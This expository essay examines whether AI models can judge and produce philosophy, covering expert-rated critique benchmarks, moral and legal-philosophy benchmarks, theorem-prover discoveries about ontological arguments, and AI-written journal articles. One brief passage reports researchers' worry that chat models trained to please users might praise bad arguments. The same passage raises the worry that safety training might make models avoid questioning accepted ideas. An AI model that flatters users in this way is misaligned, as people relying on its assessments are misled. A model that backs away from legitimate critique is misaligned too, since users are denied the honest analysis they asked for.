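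Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. The model correctly wrote that premise 1 describes what someone believes. The critique fails for this reason, but the model went on to write that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, but a typical kind of error, in which the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thinking. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

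### How closely the experts agree

Expert ratings are only worth comparing models with if the experts mostly agree with each other. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues add up the differences between two sets of scores. The difference in overall score counts for half of the total. The difference in centrality times strength has a weight of 0.2, correctness and clarity have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue have 0.05 each. (They use a simpler formula when the human rater could barely understand the critique.) Opus 4 and Emery Cooper differed on only three of these items for the failed Aunt Dahlia critique, so the total is

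$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.73.$$

Identical ratings would give 0. Chi Nguyen, another of the experts, differed from Cooper by 0.045 on the same critique.

Over larger parts of the dataset, the other experts were closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5, which was the best model in the study:

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
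|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The gap is real but not enormous, and Cooper and colleagues think the top models are beginning to approach expert performance.

A more careful test used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all of the critiques and two more rated some, without seeing each other's scores. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions to change a score only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed. Depending on the expert, their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison slightly favors the experts, since each one's final ratings are part of the average.

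The raters settled nearly all their large disagreements through discussion. Most of these came from reading a text differently or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. The high overall agreement is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset. It also weakens the checking objection, at least in its simplest form, because people who can't verify a philosophical answer can still often agree on whether a particular argument for it works.

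Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is a comparison between someone born without legs and someone whose government removes their legs just after birth. Both live with the same limitation, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. Three experts rated the critique between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper rated it 0.35. How good it is depends on how compelling one finds the comparison, and rereading won't settle that. Philosophers disagree about the case of Henry and the barn in the same way.

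Another critique concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating people. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether the position already accounted for this obvious drawback. The remaining disagreement was about how to interpret the position, and each side still found the other's reading implausible.

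### How the models scored

Cooper and colleagues based their main ranking of models on a different measure, which depends only on whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. They had good reason to avoid absolute scores, because a judge that read nothing and gave every critique the dataset's average overall score, a bit over 0.3, would have a lower mean squared error than all but a few frontier models. Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, so a weak judge does best by always guessing near the average.

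The ranking measure compares a model's scores for two critiques with an expert's scores, $r_i$ and $r_j$, where $r_i$ is higher. The model's error is 0 if it also scores critique $i$ higher, $r_i - r_j$ if it scores critique $j$ higher, and half that difference if it scores them the same. Cooper and colleagues average these errors over all pairs for each position and then over all positions. Misranking two critiques that the expert scored almost equally therefore adds very little to the average error.

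For example, suppose an expert scores three critiques of one position 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43. One model scores them 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60. It gets only the comparison between the two mediocre critiques wrong, so its error is $(0 + 0 + 0.02)/3$, or about 0.007. Another model scores them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. It also gets one of the three comparisons wrong, but it ranks a mediocre critique above the excellent one, so its error is $(0.45 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.15$.

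The full ranking covers 856 pairs of critiques and uses Emery Cooper's scores as the standard. These are some of the results, with the date of each model version:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.158 |
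| Random scores | 0.173 |

The margins of error are around 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models means little, but GPT-5 is clearly better than GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is hardly distinguishable from chance. Random scores get half of the comparisons wrong on average, so a judge that got every comparison backwards would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is 23% of that, which means it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong if larger differences count for more. That is accurate enough to help an author sort through many objections, but the author still can't safely ignore the ones it ranks low.

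On the 52 critiques that the experts discussed, their initial ratings had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. But the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is 0.07, so the test is too small to show how far GPT-5 was behind the experts.

Cooper and colleagues had worried that better models might be worse judges. Developers train chat models to please their users, which might lead the models to praise bad arguments. Safety training could also make models less likely to question widely accepted ideas. Neither effect was strong enough to keep newer and larger models from generally doing better, much as they do on other tests.

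Letting models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer made little difference to how well they judged the philosophical critiques, though it has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 only from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 0.111 either way. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions.

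That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The prompt was simple and included no examples, and Cooper and colleagues believe that longer reasoning can improve scores. The models may have had the ability but not used it, as apparently happened when Opus 4 identified premise 1 as being about a belief and then didn't take this into account. If the explanation is right, it matters a good deal for the checking objection, because progress in mathematics would not automatically bring progress in philosophy. Expert ratings like these could be used to train models.

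### What could be wrong with the scores

A model might do well on this dataset without understanding the arguments. The AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the team's long ones are almost always strong, so a model could score much better just by recognising the team's writing style. Style could also have influenced the human raters, who could often tell when a language model had written a critique, even though the rating procedure hid this from them.

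The selection of critiques may have lowered some scores. The team deliberately included AI-written critiques on which the best AI judges of the time disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly praised. This makes the test harder, perhaps unfairly so for the models that served as judges.

The ranking measure is noisy because relatively few positions have a good mixture of strong and weak critiques. It also depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper. When GPT-5 disagrees with her, the main ranking counts this as GPT-5's mistake, although three other experts also disagreed with her on the critique about legs and freedom. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

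The ranking is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do at the end of 2026, because its newest models date from August 2025. The trend from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 suggests that later models would do better. It would be especially useful to know whether they have closed the gap with the other experts or whether their longer reasoning still brings no benefit.

### When the rubric is the problem

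Expert scoring standards can also make models look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues. For each dilemma, philosophers listed what a good analysis should do, such as mention a particular person's interests. A model wrote an analysis, and an automated judge decided whether it fulfilled each item. Even the best models fulfilled only about 60% to 75% of the items.

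Zhu and Lazar think this comparison is unfair. No sensible answer to a dilemma mentions everything that might be relevant, so leaving something out does not show that the model failed to see it. They therefore asked models to list what might be relevant, as the philosophers had. On 100 of the dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the philosophers' lists contained, whereas its ordinary answers had scored 70.9%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 88% and 68.2%.

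They also found that, on 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the lists of eleven models contained 5,748 considerations that the philosophers had left out and lacked 2,542 that the philosophers had included. They found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke MoReBench's own rule that items should be general. When they rewrote these lists to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

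The last result is the most damaging to the benchmark because it shows that many of the lost points came from how the philosophers had worded the lists. In the comparison of lists, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' considerations, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%. A test that ranks the two models in that order probably isn't measuring moral judgment. It may mostly reward listing everything that could matter, which language models do readily. Zhu and Lazar accept that making a list shows what a model knows, and that organising the considerations into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

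A model could list every relevant consideration and still give irrelevant ones too much weight. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues in which emotional details unrelated to the moral question shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Sounding like an expert

Another way to test a model is to ask people how good its answers seem. According to Zhu and Lazar, Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that people could rate a language model's moral expertise about as highly as an expert ethicist's. In the three-year study that Weinberg reported, philosophers also rated AI answers without knowing their source.

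An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A reader can be badly wrong about both, so an argument that seems good may not be sound. Clear prose, a calm tone, the right technical terms and a fair-minded paragraph about the other side all make advice seem more expert, and a model can supply these whether or not its reasoning is good. Opus 4's assessment of the Aunt Dahlia critique is wrong, but it has most of these qualities. It goes through the rubric in order, uses the vocabulary of the subject and names a supposed fallacy. It might well convince someone who had not already thought about the difference between reporting a belief and endorsing it.

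The finding about the ethicist could therefore mean either that the model's moral reasoning was about as good as the ethicist's or that the people judging it couldn't tell the difference. Ratings of perceived expertise can't distinguish these explanations, and the second becomes more worrying as models get better at writing. Cooper and colleagues reduce the problem by having raters identify which claim a critique attacks and then decide separately whether it succeeds, but the raters still have to notice any mistakes.

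### Predicting what a judge will decide

Legal philosophy offers a test that depends less on anyone's impression of quality. Judges who read the same statutes and precedents can reach opposite decisions, partly because they have different views about what law is and how to interpret it. Since judges publish their decisions, researchers can test whether a model understands a judge's philosophy well enough to predict that judge's decisions.

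*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a benchmark built from 489 United States Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. For 110 of these cases, three annotators with training in legal philosophy read both opinions and answered fourteen questions about each. One question was whether the opinion leans towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which treats law as a matter of social fact. Annotators could also answer that it was hard to say.

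Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Models from 2026 agreed with the annotators almost as often, and did best on the same five questions as the humans. This suggests the models can recognise a philosophical outlook in a long text about as reliably as a trained reader, which supports Noichl's plan to use them to map positions.

Applying the outlook to a new case was harder. Zheng and colleagues had models annotate a justice's earlier opinions and averaged the annotations into a profile. They then gave a model this profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, and asked how the justice would answer. The model was not given the justice's name. Each case appears twice, once with a justice from the majority and once with a dissenter, and the two justices gave opposite answers. A model without the profile receives identical information both times, so its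 accuracy is 50% by design.

With the profile, the ten models averaged 61.7%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 71.2%, Claude Opus 5 reached 65.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 51.5%, barely better than with no profile. Zheng and colleagues call the accuracy of frontier models "fairly high", which seems to overstate it.

The models were also strongly biased toward the Court's answer, which the averages don't show. Without a profile, they gave that answer 91% of the time, possibly because their training data included the decisions. The profile raised their accuracy on dissenters from 9% to 41%, but they still got most dissenters wrong. Some of these errors may be due to the profile's fourteen averages, which might not contain enough information to predict a justice's vote. In that case, even an excellent legal philosopher would miss many of the dissents.

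## What have computers discovered in formal philosophy?

Some philosophical arguments are short and exact enough to translate into logic, and a computer can then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers call this work computational metaphysics. It began in the 2000s, and most of its discoveries came from programs that search for proofs by fixed rules, an older kind of AI than language models.

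### Turning an argument into logic

Take an argument with two premises:

1. Anything that can feel pain has moral standing.
2. This crab can feel pain.
3. So this crab has moral standing.

Someone formalises the argument by replacing its phrases with symbols. If $P$ stands for being able to feel pain, $M$ for having moral standing and $c$ for the crab, the premises are $\forall x(Px \to Mx)$ and $Pc$, and the conclusion is $Mc$.

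An automated theorem prover looks for a proof without further help. *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence* (Vestrucci 2022) explains how one such program, Prover9, works. It adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises, rewrites everything as lists of alternatives, and combines them until it reaches a contradiction. Here the first premise becomes "either $x$ can't feel pain or $x$ has moral standing". Combining this with $Pc$ gives $Mc$, which contradicts the added $\neg Mc$, so the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false.

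A model finder instead searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Without premise 1, it would quickly find one in which a crab feels pain and has no moral standing. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, checks every step of a proof that a person or another program has written. Isabelle/HOL can also pass problems to provers and model finders.

None of these programs can find out whether crabs feel pain. Prover9 would produce the same proof if $P$ meant "has ten legs" and $M$ meant "is a mammal".

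### Anselm's argument from one premise

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that such a being must exist in reality, since otherwise something greater would be conceivable. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalised the argument by hand in 1991. In their logic, "there is" covers everything conceivable and "exists" covers only what is real, so the argument does not assume its conclusion at the start. They used three premises:

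- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- If *the* conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

The second premise guarantees that at most one thing fits the description, which justifies the word "the" in the third. The premise is odd because, as Vestrucci points out, it rules out ties in greatness, so even of two matching pebbles, one would have to be greater.

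In 2011 Oppenheimer and Zalta gave a version of this to Prover9, and the proof it returned did not use the first two premises. This led them to an argument from the third alone. Call the thing described $g$:

1. Suppose $g$ does not exist.
2. Then, by the premise, something conceivable is greater than $g$.
3. Nothing can be greater than $g$ unless the description of $g$ picks something out, so it does.
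4. Whatever a description picks out fits the description, so nothing conceivable is greater than $g$.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so $g$ exists.

Oppenheimer and Zalta found the simpler version illuminating because it showed how little the argument needs and made clear that line 4 applies the description of $g$ to $g$ itself. They regard this as a diagonal argument, the type of reasoning Georg Cantor used to prove that the real numbers can't be paired off with the whole numbers. Such arguments usually show that something does not exist, whereas Anselm's concludes that God exists.

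The philosopher Paweł Garbacz replied in 2012 in *PROVER9's Simplification Explained Away*. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta accept that their translation was at fault and credit Garbacz with noticing some of the problems. Prover9's language has no phrases of the form "the such-and-such", so they had to paraphrase them, and they used the same formula for two different claims. They also gave God a name, and in Prover9 every name must refer to something. Rushby, in *Computational Metaphysics*, illustrates the danger with "the present King of France is bald". One has to know that there is a present King of France before using that phrase in a proof. With a more careful translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but Oppenheimer and Zalta now describe it as their own construction,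 inspired by Prover9's output, rather than as the proof the program found.

There is a fairly strong logical case that the argument begs the question. If the description of $g$ picks nothing out, then $g$ doesn't exist and nothing is greater than it, which makes the premise false. So nobody should accept the premise without already accepting that $g$ exists. Moreover, the second half of the premise, that something conceivable is greater than $g$, can't be true. An "if … then" claim with an impossible second half is true only when its first half is false. The premise is therefore true exactly when $g$ exists, which makes it logically equivalent to the conclusion.

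Someone could still have an independent reason to believe the premise. But as Vestrucci reports, Oppenheimer and Zalta wrote in 2011 that the premise is questionable, and that without such a reason the argument fails to show that God exists. In 2021 they offered a replacement, which states that for *anything* that fits the description and does not exist, something greater is conceivable. An atheist can accept this more easily, because it is true if nothing fits the description. With this replacement, however, the argument needs the other two premises again.

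The proof with fewer premises is the worse argument because it combines in one sentence several claims that people would want to discuss separately, including Anselm's most disputed idea, that existing makes a thing greater. No version of the program's output is evidence for or against that idea.

### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

The logician Kurt Gödel left a manuscript from 1970 with a different argument for God's existence. It is about "positive" properties, a notion the axioms govern but do not define. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Three of the axioms matter here:

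- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property entails another property, that one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

One property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first has the second. Gödel also needed to define necessary existence, and he did it by way of essences. His definition was that $Y$ is an essence of $x$ if and only if $Y$ entails all of $x$'s properties:

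$$\forall Z\,(Zx \to \Box\forall y\,(Yy \to Zy)),$$

where $\Box$ means "necessarily". A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.

The definition has a hole, which Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, describe: it doesn't require $x$ to have the property that is its essence. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

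1. Nothing could be non-identical to itself. This property therefore entails every other, as there can't be an exception.
2. So being non-identical to itself is an essence of everything.
3. A thing could therefore exist necessarily only if something had to be non-identical to itself. So nothing could exist necessarily.
4. Necessary existence is then also a property that nothing could have, and it entails every property as well.
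5. But necessary existence is positive, so every property it entails is positive. That includes both members of each pair of a property and its negation, which the first axiom forbids.

The full proof must also cover possible worlds from which no world is possible, but those lead to a contradiction even faster. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) confirms that the derivation needs no special assumptions about how possibility and necessity work.

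Dana Scott, who transcribed Gödel's notes, had added the missing clause, which requires $x$ to have $Y$. With that clause, self-non-identity is not an essence of anything, so the derivation stops at step 2. Gödel had included the same clause in an earlier version, so he may have forgotten it in 1970.

Philosophers discussed Gödel's ontological argument for about forty years without noticing a contradiction in it. A theorem prover called Leo-II detected the contradiction in 2013, according to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*. Kirchner and colleagues describe part of the search as "blind-guessing", in which Leo-II tried replacing a variable with the property of not being identical to itself. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, who had encoded the axioms, needed a long time to understand the refutation and rebuild it in Isabelle. They explained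 it so that people without training in theorem proving could follow it.

This showed that Gödel's 1970 axioms can't all be true, and anyone who follows the five steps has no reason to debate it further. The result is narrow, though, and doesn't affect Scott's version. Provers have found Scott's axioms consistent and the proof valid, so the dispute has moved to whether those axioms are true.

The main worry is that Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result called modal collapse. If it is raining, it could not have been dry, and on one reading nobody has free will. Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed this out, and provers quickly confirmed it. Most philosophers who worked on the problem took the collapse as a reason to change the axioms. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of the first axiom, so that a property and its negation can both fail to be positive, and rewrote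 the definitions of essence and of God-like. His argument is valid and avoids the collapse, but it allows several God-like beings. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" only to properties that a thing has in every possible world if it has them in any. Kirchner and colleagues note that this is far from the everyday idea, since honesty could count as positive only if every honest person had been incapable of dishonesty.

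Computers confirmed that both repairs block the collapse. Whether either gives the right account of a positive property is still a matter for argument.

### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

In the third case, the computer contributed more by strictly checking a theory than by discovering something new. Zalta's theory of abstract objects is meant as a foundation for metaphysics and mathematics. In this theory, an object can relate to a property in two ways. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, because the stories describe him as one but no such person solves crimes. The theory's central axiom is that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

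Without restrictions, this axiom leads to a paradox that Romane Clark and George Boolos found independently. Let $K$ be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. By the axiom, some abstract object encodes $K$ and nothing else. If it exemplifies $K$, then it encodes a property that it lacks. The only property it encodes is $K$, so it lacks $K$. If it lacks $K$, then it encodes a property that it lacks, so it exemplifies $K$.

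Zalta had blocked the paradox with a rule of grammar that no complex property could be formed from a formula containing a claim about encoding, so $K$ was not well formed. But the rule did not cover encoding claims inside a definite description. One could therefore take a property $G$ that everything has, and form the property of being an $x$ such that *the thing that is identical to $x$ and encodes a property it lacks* is $G$. Since everything is $G$, $x$ fails this condition only if no such thing exists. The new property therefore applies to exactly the same objects as $K$, so the paradox returns.

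Daniel Kirchner came across this while translating the theory into Isabelle/HOL for his master's thesis, as Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta recount in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (2017). A basic rule of the theory was that an object has the property of being such-and-such if and only if it *is* such-and-such. They couldn't derive this rule in the computer version for some properties with descriptions in them, and Isabelle/HOL helped them show that it failed in their model of the theory. They then assumed the rule for those properties, and the assumption turned out to be inconsistent. They worked out a human-readable version of the formal proof and recognised the old paradox.

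They repaired the theory by dropping the rule of grammar. The current version lets people write down any such property, including $K$, but the paradoxical expressions refer to nothing, like "the present King of France". The computer model also led to other improvements. Zalta had proved that the theory implies the existence of at least six different properties. Their model contained at least 16, which led them to prove within the theory itself that there must be 16.

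People chose that repair. They could have chosen a stricter grammar instead, but the choice had to preserve the theorems they cared about. The repair shows how to state the theory without this contradiction, but it doesn't give a reason to believe the theory, and it will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that Sherlock Holmes is any kind of object.

### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

These results are small compared with the mathematics of 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude. Two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times'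 *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

People could trust the proof before anybody understood it. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but admits in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". The written-out draft he describes there is more than 250,000 pages long. Two months earlier, leading mathematicians had complained that solving a problem is not the same as understanding it, but they did not deny that such problems get solved.

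This suggests an argument about philosophy:

1. AI can find proofs of extremely hard claims, and computers can check them.
2. People can formalise philosophical arguments.
3. So AI can settle philosophical questions by proving the answers.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A checked proof of a philosophical claim shows only that the claim is true if the proof's premises are. The same is true in mathematics, but it matters much less there because mathematicians mostly agree on the axioms and want to know what follows from them.

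Even for the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could not check everything. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. As International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains, experts still had to confirm that the statement was the real hypothesis and that the proof contained no hidden assumptions. The first task was easier because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The statement's terms have exact definitions that every specialist accepts.

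Nothing comparable exists for "greater than" in Anselm's sense or for "positive" in Gödel's. Even Oppenheimer and Zalta, who are experts on their own formalisation, took years to correct how they had translated "the". For the concepts philosophers argue about most, such as knowledge, a definition that everyone accepted would already solve the problem. A prover given the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would never find a contradiction in the case of Smith and his ten coins unless someone added the premise that Smith does not know.

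Gödel's argument also shows that validity does little to decide between rival premises. Benzmüller's Lean collection includes a proof, from reversed axioms, that an evil being necessarily exists. Lean accepts both this proof and Scott's. The collection also includes a proof, from one version of Gödel's own axioms, that no being could have all the properties that are *not* positive. Since all of these proofs are correct, anyone using them to decide whether God or a devil exists has to assess the axioms.

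### Could AI choose the premises too?

Someone impressed by the mathematics could answer that choosing premises is just another skill that AI may acquire, since people learned it without a proof checker. Computers already take part in the work. Benzmüller reports in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they helped researchers explore new and simpler variants of the argument, though he leaves it to theologians and philosophers to assess them.

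Benzmüller produced the Lean collection interactively with the language model Claude, but his paper doesn't rely on Claude being right, because a program compared 548 statements with the originals and Lean checked all the proofs. In July 2026 he gave a talk about questions that he and Scott had left open, and suggested that current AI systems might help settle them. One was whether the possible existence of a God-like being implies its necessary existence even without the assumption, needed in earlier proofs, that if one world is possible from another, the reverse is also true. Proofs followed within a day of the talk.

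The answer was yes, but Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, thinks it came "too cheaply to convince". Gödel's axiom was that a combination of positive properties is itself positive, and a footnote extended it to "any number of summands". The proof relied on reading "any number" to include zero, and drew its conclusion from a combination of no properties. It was valid, but Benzmüller doubted that an axiom about combining properties should have such strong consequences when there is nothing to combine. He therefore required at least two different properties, compared this reading with four others, and proved the results again. In one version of Gödel's argument, the new reading made a God-like being impossible until Benzmüller adjusted another definition.

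Once he had settled on an interpretation, AI was again very quick. Within days, Björn Lindheim, working with a system of Claude agents, disproved a conjecture from an earlier draft of the article and answered several of its remaining questions, all of which were about what follows logically from what.

An AI could search for better axioms, such as a set that is consistent, implies that a God-like being exists and avoids modal collapse. Software can test for all three, though it won't always get an answer. But the single axiom "a God-like being necessarily exists" might well pass these tests, and it would be useless as an argument for the same reason as Anselm's one premise. The axioms would also have to be believable to someone who doesn't yet accept the conclusion. No program can check that, and it requires the kind of judgment that Cooper and colleagues tested, in which GPT-5 still trailed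 the human experts in 2025.

Later models may well be better at it, and nothing about formal logic prevents them from becoming very good. But people would then rely on the model's judgment about the premises, which Lean's guarantee does not cover.

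## Has AI produced original philosophy?

Leo-II was the first to find the contradiction in Gödel's axioms, but people had chosen the axioms and put them into a form it could search. A language model can start from a question in plain English and write a whole article about it, which at least gives it a chance to produce an original advance. Its output is an original advance only if it is new and good, and the new part came from the model rather than the user.

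A philosophical contribution counts as original if it is new to the people working on the question. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes philosophical conversations in which language models produced many striking phrases that Google searches couldn't find on the internet, but new wording is not enough, because a model can put a very old argument into words that nobody has used before. Some critics say that AI only rewords old ideas. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), asks which of us can honestly claim to have had a completely new one. Requiring that would be too strict, since even Gettier had forerunners. Svensson is also right that much philosophical work consists of interpretations, analyses and surveys, but an AI can do this work well without making an advance.

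In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine a referee reading an article that summarises the literature accurately, identifies a problem and solves it in a unique and compelling way, in prose as good as Bertrand Russell's. Few human papers meet that standard, and an AI paper would be good enough if specialists had to answer its argument.

Tracing where an idea came from is usually the hardest part. Someone who asks a model to defend the view that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge, has supplied Sosa's idea, while someone who asks only for an original paper about knowledge has supplied just the topic. Most real uses fall in between, and the idea might also have come from a third person. Svensson recounts a dispute of this kind in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster was using ChatGPT in his work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question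 about the equations of fluid flow, when OpenAI published a solution. He alleges that OpenAI's model had stored his unfinished work. Whether or not he is right, a philosopher who got a brilliant argument from a chatbot could have similar trouble finding its source.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues published an experiment with GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. They trained it further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind, and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model for each question, and 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

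*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research on language models, the experts clearly beat chance, but by less than expected.

For each question, the experts saw the real answer alongside four written by the model. They chose the real answer 51% of the time and one of the model's answers 49% of the time, so each imitation drew about 12% of their choices on average. That was still impressive for a model that is now very weak.

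But the experiment tested whether the model's answers resembled Dennett's, so a perfect imitation would only have said what Dennett would have said. If the model had made an argument foreign to Dennett's way of thinking, the experts could have used this to rule the answer out. The model might also have produced a new argument that sounded like him, but nobody was looking for one. Schwitzgebel now thinks that journals should reject AI-written submissions. His reason, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), is that a text by a human expert is better evidence that its view is worth thinking about.

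### Could a model earn a PhD?

In late 2024, Rebecca Lowe, who has a PhD in philosophy, wrote that GPT "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic". This was a strong claim, because a doctoral thesis is supposed to make an original contribution. She was talking about OpenAI's o1, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering. Readers of Daily Nous' *GPT could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* argued about her post at length.

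One reader asked ChatGPT about the four-category ontology of E. J. Lowe, Rebecca Lowe's father, who divided everything that exists into substances, kinds, modes and attributes. A mode is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of one tomato, while an attribute is the property in general, such as redness. ChatGPT got the theory wrong until the reader supplied the right answer. Another reader posted a transcript from the paid version, which did better and also raised objections, including that the theory might be circular because substances depend on kinds, modes depend on substances and attributes depend on modes.

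A commenter called David pointed out that the model had not identified any circle. Its list runs from attributes to modes to substances to kinds, and stops there. The model seems to have raised circularity because it is a standard objection to systems of this sort. Rob Hughes, another commenter, found the same pattern in a simpler case. He asked o1 how to get exactly 4 litres of water with a 4-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. It filled the 5-litre jug and poured from it into the 4-litre jug. The pouring was unnecessary, but it is needed in a well-known puzzle with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug.

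Those failures are two years old. More recently, a writer trained in political theory asked the newest models for a paper in that field and concluded, in Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*, that AI can now write convincing academic papers. The writer also complains that people who deny that AI is creative often turn out to believe that only human work can be creative, which makes the denial true by definition. The complaint is fair, but a convincing paper may only be competent, and most competent papers are not advances.

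### An article written largely by Claude

The most debated case is an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published in the summer of 2026. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted the article, but Claude had written most of it. The editors knew about Claude's role when they published it.

Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, says that he worked with Claude as "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields". He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest. Svensson describes the article as written entirely by Claude, which slightly overstates Claude's role.

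Goldstein is the only named author. The acknowledgements mention Claude, and Goldstein included a report on how he used it. In an email cited by Svensson, Jason Brennan, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors. The byline is therefore weak evidence of who did the work.

Publication in a journal this selective is weaker evidence of quality here than it would normally be, because the editors had another reason to publish the article. Linacre writes that they hoped to start a debate about scholarship and the use of AI. Brennan, like Goldstein, described the article as an experiment, and the journal has since prohibited AI-authored content, as Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports.

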